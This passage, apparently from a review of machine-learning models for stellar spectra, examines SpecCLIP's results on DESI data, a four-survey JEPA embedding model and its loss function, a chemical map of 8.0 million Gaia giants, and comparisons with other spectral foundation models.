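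Zhao and colleagues made this plot for 126,253 stars from DESI's early data release. The plain network separated the two bands even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised [α/Fe] for the more metal-poor stars, where the values had been too low. Values from DESI's own template-fitting pipeline showed no clear separation in the same plot.

The contrast with earlier work is smaller than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They write that the two sequences do not appear in the DESI catalogue paper, but Koposov and colleagues do report "some slight bimodality" there near [Fe/H] = −0.5. Zhang and colleagues had also separated the disks in the early DESI data by measuring magnesium alone. They argue that DESI's overall [α/Fe] hides the separation because it also reflects silicon, calcium and titanium, which differ less between the two sequences. Training on LAMOST first isn't essential, since a network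 trained only on the 2,069 DESI stars also separated the sequences at the higher learning rate.

The study also measures how closely each plot matches APOGEE's, using a score called the maximum mean discrepancy. Fine-tuning improved this score, but the score is a poor test of whether the disks are separate. Its formula defines the similarity of two stars as exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between them on the plot, so stars 0.2 dex apart count as 92 per cent similar. The score therefore depends mostly on the overall shape of the distribution. The APOGEE comparison sample is also a different set of 7,608 stars, so even perfect estimates wouldn't match it exactly.

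A network could produce two clear bands even if it inferred [α/Fe] from other elements that usually vary with it, rather than from the right lines. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this during training by comparing their network's response to each element with the response in physical models. Zhao and colleagues' plain network was trained without this check, but its [α/Fe] values agree with APOGEE's for individual stars, which shows that they are informative.

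### Why the embeddings did not help more

The LAMOST encoder's narrow wavelength range can't explain why the plain network sometimes did better, because both used the same range. The encoder's modest size is also a weak explanation, since a network a twentieth as large gave better results for [α/Fe].

The fixed encoder is a more plausible cause. It had learned only from LAMOST spectra, and fine-tuning could change only the MLP that followed it. *Finetuning Stellar Spectra Foundation Models with LoRA* (Zhao, Ting and colleagues, 2025) had already partly tested this by adapting the encoder with 86 unlabelled DESI spectra and the MLP with 89 labelled ones. On 396 test stars, adapting the encoder as well as the MLP raised R² for [Fe/H] from 0.716 to 0.772. With aligned embeddings, adapting the earlier layers lowered it from 0.794 to 0.780. For the 60 metal-poor stars, R² was negative with every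 method. But 86 spectra are very few for an encoder with 43 million weights, so a larger sample might still help.

The large number of LAMOST labels may also have reduced SpecCLIP's advantage. In their August 2026 review, Zhao and Ting argue that foundation models are most useful when labels are scarce, and that direct training is hard to beat when labels are plentiful. The team trained the plain network on about 90,000 labelled stars before applying it to DESI. They came closest to testing the scarce-label case when they trained new MLPs on embeddings of the 2,069 DESI stars alone. The best of these had an R² of 0.877 for iron, about the same as the 0.880 from training directly on spectra, but the low learning rate makes both figures unreliable.

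Zhao and Ting also consider whether transformers are unsuited to spectra, and conclude that existing studies can't distinguish this explanation from a lack of training data. To test the fixed encoder properly, researchers could adapt it with many thousands of unlabelled DESI spectra and keep everything else the same. In a later study, some of the same authors trained a separate encoder on DESI spectra.

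### A procedure for a new survey

The DESI results suggest the following steps for an astronomer who wants to use SpecCLIP's LAMOST encoder with another telescope:

1. **Match the input.** Convert the spectra to the same 1,462 wavelengths and use the same normalisation code. If the new instrument is sharper than LAMOST, also try blurring its spectra to a resolving power of 1,800. If it doesn't cover 400 to 560 nm, the encoder can't be used without retraining.

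2. **Choose the test stars first.** Find stars that a high-resolution survey has also observed, and divide them so that warm, cool, metal-rich and metal-poor stars all appear in both the fine-tuning and test sets. A few hundred metal-poor test stars would give a much firmer result than 79.

3. **Train the plain baseline.** Train an MLP on normalised LAMOST spectra with the same labels as the MLPs that use embeddings. Zhao and colleagues offer their trained networks only on request. For DESI iron abundances, the overall R² to beat is 0.873 without fine-tuning and 0.923 with it. A new survey needs its own figures, because R² depends on the range of stars in the test.

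4. **Include the survey's own pipeline, after calibration.** Koposov and colleagues found offsets of about 0.1 to 0.25 dex between DESI's iron values and those of APOGEE and GALAH. A simple correction based on temperature, with separate versions for dwarfs and giants, brought the typical difference below 0.1 dex. A network that learned from APOGEE labels has an unfair advantage over uncorrected values.

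5. **Fine-tune each property separately.** Start with 100 to 200 stars to remove offsets, and aim for 1,000 to 2,000 to reduce the scatter. Try a residual head and LoRA with several learning rates, and choose between them using validation stars that are in neither of the other two sets.

6. **Check each kind of star.** If fine-tuning makes the metal-poor estimates worse, keep the unchanged network for those stars. The choice has to depend on a first estimate of [Fe/H], since the true value is unknown, so look for an artificial jump where one network takes over from the other.

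7. **Test on other labels and fainter stars.** *Stellar parameters and abundances for 3.2 million DESI DR1 spectra* (2026) compares its results with 3,455 GALAH stars as well as 6,719 from APOGEE. Adding noise to the spectra of bright labelled stars gives an idea of the errors for faint ones, which rarely have labels.

If SpecCLIP's embeddings don't beat the plain MLP on these tests, the plain MLP is the better choice for estimating that property. It is also faster to run and easier to examine with saliency maps.

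## Changing the training objective and adding more surveys

In the SpecCLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues planned to add four more kinds of spectrum: LAMOST's medium-resolution spectra, and those from APOGEE, DESI and the Prime Focus Spectrograph on the Subaru telescope. Each would have its own encoder, and contrastive training with decoders would connect it to the others. *JEPA for astronomy*, a November 2026 study by Xiaosheng Zhao, Yuan-Sen Ting and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, carried out part of this plan by adding APOGEE and DESI. It reused SpecCLIP's encoders for Gaia and LAMOST, but dropped the decoders and replaced contrastive training with a method that uses no mismatched pairs. The new method made a star's composition slightly easier to read from its Gaia embedding than contrastive training did.

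### The objection to contrastive training

Contrastive training pushes the embeddings of different stars apart, even those of the Sun and a solar twin. This prevents collapse, in which every star gets the same embedding. The JEPA team objects that collapse is a defect of the training method, and that nothing in the physics requires the embeddings to be pushed apart.

The modality gap between the surveys' embeddings is another drawback. Because of it, a formula that converts LAMOST embeddings into temperatures could give wrong temperatures for Gaia embeddings of the same stars. The study doesn't show whether its own method closes this gap, because it analyses only Gaia embeddings.

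The team has a different objection to training by reconstruction. A network that has to rebuild every point of a spectrum must also record noise, calibration errors and leftover light from the night sky, which can account for much of the variation between spectra. The Gaia and LAMOST encoders were trained this way, so the new method can reorganise the information they kept but can't recover what they lost.

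### How the new loss works

In their August 2026 review, Zhao and Ting called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) the most speculative of four research directions for astronomy. In the version they described, a small extra network predicts one embedding from another. The November model has no such predictor and is trained to make the embeddings of matched spectra agree.

Each spectrum passes through a fixed encoder and then a trainable network called a head, which outputs the 768 numbers that astronomers would later use. During training only, a further network called a projector turns these into a list *z* of 128 numbers, none of them negative. All the surveys share one projector. The first loss term compares the lists from two spectra of the same star, a and b:

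L_inv = average over pairs of (1/128) Σ_c (z_a,c − z_b,c)²

If the two lists differ by 0.1 in every position, the pair contributes 0.01. This term alone would allow collapse, so the second term constrains the distribution of embeddings across the whole batch:

R = average over directions u of (1/N) Σ_j [(u·z)₍ⱼ₎ − (u·t)₍ⱼ₎]²

Here N is the number of embeddings from one survey in the batch, and *t* is a set of N random lists drawn from a chosen target distribution. The program picks a random direction *u* and reduces each embedding and each target list to a single number, its position along *u*. It sorts the stars' numbers and the target's numbers separately, then compares them in order, smallest with smallest and so on. The subscript (j) marks the j-th smallest value. Each training step repeats this for 8,192 directions.

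Suppose three stars have positions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and their target values are 0.0, 0.5 and 1.3. The average squared difference is 0.06. If all three stars collapse to 0.5, it rises to about 0.30. Identical embeddings can't match targets with a fixed spread, so collapse always leaves some error.

To create the target, the program draws each of the 128 numbers from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then replaces negative values with zero, which makes about half of the numbers zero. Each number is meant to behave like the strength of a feature that some stars have and others lack.

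The total loss is 25 L_inv + 125 R, with R averaged over the surveys. R spreads the stars out as a group but does almost nothing to separate any particular pair. With four surveys, each batch contains 384 embeddings per survey, so neighbouring target values near the middle of the sorted list are only about 0.004 apart, compared with an overall spread of about 0.6. A solar twin can therefore stay very close to the Sun while adding almost nothing to the loss.

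The team also tried two other ways of preventing collapse. One used a Gaussian target, and the other controlled only the spread of each number and the correlations between them. Both aligned the surveys but gave slightly worse estimates of stellar properties.

### Four surveys and six kinds of pair

The two-survey models train on the same pairs of Gaia and LAMOST spectra as SpecCLIP. The four-survey models use every possible pairing:

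| Surveys | Matched pairs |
|---|---|
| Gaia and LAMOST | 820,568 |
| Gaia and APOGEE | 454,355 |
| Gaia and DESI | 313,212 |
| DESI and LAMOST | 260,063 |
| APOGEE and LAMOST | 145,195 |
| APOGEE and DESI | 16,732 |

Each training step takes the same number of pairs from each row. Training therefore goes through the 16,732 pairs in the last row about 49 times for every pass through the first row.

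DESI has its own encoder, with the same design as the LAMOST one. This avoids applying a LAMOST encoder to an instrument it wasn't trained on, as the February 2026 test did. But the study doesn't report results for DESI embeddings, so we can't tell from it whether a dedicated encoder works better there. APOGEE's encoder is a transformer that takes in the wavelength, measurement error and resolution along with the brightness values. Training updates only the heads and the projector, which have 33.8 million weights, and leaves the 142 million weights in the four encoders fixed.

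The team trained JEPA and contrastive (CLIP) models on two and on four surveys, then compared them with each other and with the Gaia autoencoder before any alignment. JEPA and CLIP models trained on the same number of surveys use the same encoders, heads and matched spectra. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence than most in the field. In their review, Zhao and Ting complain that studies often lack a baseline in which only the pretraining differs.

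The contrastive models trained with larger batches than JEPA did, which should help them. They used 1,024 pairs instead of 256 with two surveys, and 384 per pairing instead of 128 with four. They also differ from the released versions of SpecCLIP because they have no decoders and learn the scale factor that SpecCLIP fixed at 15.5. The study therefore doesn't rank JEPA against CLIP-pr or CLIP-split. The JEPA model also has no decoders, so it can't translate spectra.

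### Reading stellar properties with a linear formula

The main test is how well a linear formula can estimate a star's properties from its Gaia embedding *h*:

estimate = b + Σₖ wₖhₖ

The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled stars by ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The linear formula can use a number in the embedding that rises steadily with temperature. It gets little from a number that rises and then falls, but an MLP may still work out the temperature by combining that number with others. The team calls the ease of reading information from an embedding "legibility". The gap between the linear and MLP results shows how much information is present but hard to extract.

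The table gives R² for the linear formula and then the MLP, on 11,327 stars kept out of the fitting.

| Property and number of labels | Unaligned | CLIP, 2 surveys | JEPA, 2 surveys | CLIP, 4 surveys | JEPA, 4 surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [α/Fe], 10,000 | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.84 |
| [α/Fe], 200 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
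| [Fe/H], 10,000 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
| [Fe/H], 200 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| log g, 200 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
| Temperature, 200 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.97 |

For [α/Fe] with 10,000 labels, aligning Gaia with LAMOST by contrastive training made the largest difference, raising the linear R² from 0.58 to 0.71. Adding APOGEE and DESI brought it to 0.75, and switching to JEPA brought it to 0.79.

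With an MLP, JEPA's lead over four-survey CLIP falls from 0.04 to 0.02, so much of JEPA's benefit comes from making the information easier for a simple formula to read. This is clearest for temperature. With two surveys and 200 labels, the linear R² was 0.94 for JEPA and 0.68 for CLIP, but with an MLP CLIP was slightly ahead, at 0.97 to 0.96.

An astronomer who only wants accurate estimates therefore has little reason to use the linear formula. Even with 200 labels, the MLP did better for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and property. The linear formula is easier to examine, though, because each weight shows how one number in the embedding affects the estimate.

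The smallest differences in the table are not reliable. The team estimated the uncertainty of the linear R² values by repeatedly resampling the test stars. The uncertainties ranged from 0.001 to 0.011 and were largest for [α/Fe] and few labels. JEPA's lead of 0.61 to 0.60 is within that range. Resampling the test stars also doesn't measure how much the results would change if the team retrained the models.

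The team discarded errors beyond three times the typical error before calculating R², so these scores don't reflect rare, large errors and aren't comparable with those in the SpecCLIP paper. For iron from Gaia spectra, the difference between SpecCLIP's 0.90 and the 0.95 here doesn't by itself show an improvement.

### Why more surveys help, and a caution

APOGEE observes infrared light at 1.5 to 1.7 micrometres, outside Gaia's range. The team thinks APOGEE spectra help in the same way as LAMOST spectra, by guiding the network to the chemical information in a Gaia spectrum. For example, two giants may have nearly identical Gaia spectra but clearly different APOGEE spectra because one has more magnesium. To match each Gaia spectrum to the correct APOGEE spectrum, the Gaia head has to rely more on the slight differences between the two Gaia spectra.

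This explanation is plausible, but the improvement from two surveys to four may have other causes. The four-survey models also train on more pairs, and the study has no two-survey control with the same amount of training. The team chose the final versions differently too. Training saves many versions of a model, and for two surveys the team kept the one with the lowest loss on stars held out of training, without using labels. That rule failed for four-survey JEPA because the loss was lowest at the start, when the embeddings were small. The embeddings grow as R spreads them out, and if they all double in size, L_inv quadruples even though the match is just as good in relative terms.

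The team therefore selected the four-survey versions by how well they predicted known stellar properties. This selection used labels, although training did not, which could give the four-survey models a small advantage over the two-survey ones. The comparison between JEPA and CLIP is more reliable because both four-survey models were selected the same way. With two surveys and no labels in the selection, JEPA still had a small lead over CLIP in the linear results for [α/Fe].

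SpecCLIP's tests of embedding size left open whether strong compression would help. The study also shows that such compression discards chemical information. When the team retrained the Gaia autoencoder with only 24, 12 and 6 numbers in its embedding, the MLP's R² for [α/Fe] fell from 0.75 to 0.57, 0.47 and 0.36.

### What the first three principal components encode

Principal-component analysis finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The method uses no labels, so the components needn't correspond to anything physical.

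In four-survey JEPA, the first two components arrange the stars in a shape like a Kiel diagram, a plot of surface gravity against temperature, with dwarfs and giants on separate branches. The third component follows iron abundance. Its median is +5.7 for thin-disk stars, whose median [Fe/H] is −0.20, and −22.8 for stars that probably came from other galaxies, whose median [Fe/H] is −1.29.

Contrastive training comes closer to this result than the plots suggest. A linear formula using only the first three components explains 69 per cent of the variation in [Fe/H] for JEPA and 68 per cent for CLIP, compared with 2 per cent for the unaligned autoencoder. JEPA is better at concentrating this information along a single axis. Its third component alone explains 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP's third component.

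The iron axis is much less useful for the most metal-poor stars. It changes little between [Fe/H] of about −1.3 and −2.4, though a star at −2.4 has less than a tenth as much iron as one at −1.3. These stars cluster at one end of the plot, but the third component can't be used to rank them by iron content.

[α/Fe] is spread over many more components. A linear formula recovers 26 per cent of its variation from the first three, 67 per cent from the first 30 and 80 per cent from all 768. The thin and thick disks form curved, interleaved bands on the plot of the first two components. Given one star from each disk, a nearest-neighbour classifier using only this plot ranks them correctly 83 per cent of the time, while a linear classifier does so 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The team attributes the [α/Fe] information in this plot to correlations between stellar populations.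 A star's position there indicates the [α/Fe] typical of similar stars, which may be wrong for an unusual star.

*Armillary* produced a similar map without a neural network. It arranges each survey's spectra separately, and its coordinates for APOGEE stars also vary almost linearly with temperature and gravity. Aligned embeddings have the further advantage that sharper spectra can improve what astronomers learn from coarse ones.

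### A chemical map of 8.0 million giants

The team then applied a four-survey JEPA model to 34.5 million public Gaia spectra. They used the estimated temperatures and gravities to select 13.0 million red giants, of which 8.7 million had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 64 at a typical point in the spectrum. The final map shows 8.0 million giants with known positions and velocities, between 3 and 12 kiloparsecs from the Galactic centre and within 3 kiloparsecs of the plane.

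The researchers divided these stars by location and plotted [α/Fe] against [Fe/H] for each group. The plots show the low-α and high-α sequences of the Milky Way's disk, and stars from Gaia–Enceladus, a galaxy that merged with the Milky Way long ago. Recovering all three is impressive because the spectra have a resolving power of only about 50. The map also covers far more stars than APOGEE has observed.

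The map's abundances come from MLPs, so it doesn't test linear readability. It also comes from a different version of the model, with the second loss term weighted twice as heavily. The team has left the details and validation of that version to a future paper. The study gives no error estimates for the map and no matching map from contrastive embeddings, so readers can't tell whether JEPA was necessary for the result.

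As with the earlier DESI plot, the two disk sequences don't prove that the network measured each star's own [α/Fe], because it could have assigned typical values learned from the APOGEE labels. The way the pattern changes across the Galaxy is better evidence, because the network receives only the spectrum, not the star's position.

Dust weakens even this evidence. The team notes that its effects may remain in the embeddings, since all the surveys observe a star through the same dust. Dividing out the overall shape of the spectra from three of the four surveys removes most of the direct signal, but SpecCLIP's Gaia embeddings still contained plenty of information about reddening after alignment with LAMOST. Dust is thickest near the Galactic plane, where low-α stars are also most common. A network could therefore learn to associate reddening with low [α/Fe], and its map would then look right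 partly because it traced dust. Researchers could check this by testing whether the errors in [α/Fe] change with reddening among stars that APOGEE has measured.

The team also acknowledges that the labelled stars don't represent the Milky Way's mix of stellar populations, because each star had to be within the brightness and colour ranges of more than one survey.

The JEPA loss also doesn't directly reward keeping information that only one survey records. With only Gaia and LAMOST, it could therefore worsen LAMOST velocity estimates, as contrastive training did. Adding DESI might help because its spectra can also show velocity, but the study doesn't test this.

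### Other models for spectra from many surveys

Other teams' general models for spectra differ most in their training data. Koblischke and Bovy (2024) trained *SpectraFM* on about 90,000 synthetic APOGEE spectra and then on real ones. They designed it for any wavelength range but tested it only on APOGEE. In one test, they fine-tuned it on 100 iron-rich stars in a new part of the spectrum. For stars below [Fe/H] = −1, its error was 0.23 dex, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on the 100 stars alone. Synthetic spectra can include metal-poor stars that a small labelled sample lacks, so this approach might help where SpecCLIP's embeddings did worst after fine-tuning.

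In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on more than 200 million stars, galaxies and quasars. The model turns images, spectra and catalogue values into tokens and learns to fill in hidden ones. The team chose this method partly because contrastive training has difficulty capturing anything beyond what two kinds of data share. A single model can then work with any combination of the kinds of data it was trained on.

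*OmniSpectra* (Islam, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate encoders for each survey. Its model labels each piece of a spectrum with the logarithm of its wavelength, so a magnesium line has nearly the same position code whichever instrument recorded it. Spectra can keep their original wavelength spacing, whereas SpecCLIP's LAMOST encoder requires 1,462 fixed points.

In *Spectra as Language*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each LAMOST spectrum as text, listing 4,901 brightness values to three decimal places. They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 3.1 to write out the star's properties from this text.

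| Model | Training data | Training task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecCLIP | LAMOST and Gaia XP | match pairs; most versions also rebuild or translate spectra | 100–168 million |
| Four-survey JEPA | Gaia XP, LAMOST, DESI and APOGEE | match pairs, control the overall distribution | 176 million |
| SpectraFM | synthetic, then real APOGEE spectra | predict labels | 8 million |
| AION-1 | SDSS and DESI spectra, Gaia XP, galaxy images | fill in hidden tokens | 300 million–3.1 billion |
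| OmniSpectra | 6.4 million spectra from eight surveys, including DESI, APOGEE and GALAH | fill in hidden pieces | 12.2 million |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 1.5 million LAMOST spectra, then about 100,000 with APOGEE labels | write labels as text | 8 billion |

No published test appears to rank all these models. The closest is by Islam and colleagues, who compared OmniSpectra with five other models on spectra from APOGEE and the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). When estimating iron abundance from APOGEE spectra, OmniSpectra had an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for AstroCLIP, the galaxy model whose design SpecCLIP adapted. The test didn't include SpecCLIP, SpectraFM or the language model. Islam and colleagues left AION-1 out of the stellar results because its public version doesn't cover APOGEE and did far worse than the other pretrained models on SDSS. The poor SDSS result is surprising because AION-1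 was trained on millions of SDSS spectra, and it may partly reflect how they used the model.

Scores from separate papers are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. The language model's typical error in iron was 0.04 dex, lower than SpecCLIP's 0.057, but its labels came from LAMOST's own pipeline, which analysed the same spectra, while most of SpecCLIP's came from APOGEE. Lu and colleagues also used APOGEE labels for single elements, and there the language model had lower errors than a conventional neural network for seven elements or spectral indicators and higher errors for eleven. Its error for magnesium was 0.12 dex, against 0.08 for the conventional network. The language model has about 190 times as many weights as SpecCLIP's LAMOST encoder and has not yet shown an advantage that would justify its size.

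Writing numbers as text may be part of the difficulty. *AstroSpecLM* (2026) connects DESI spectra to a different language model, which answers questions about them. It matched or beat specialised models at classifying objects and measuring redshifts, but was still weak at estimating a star's temperature.
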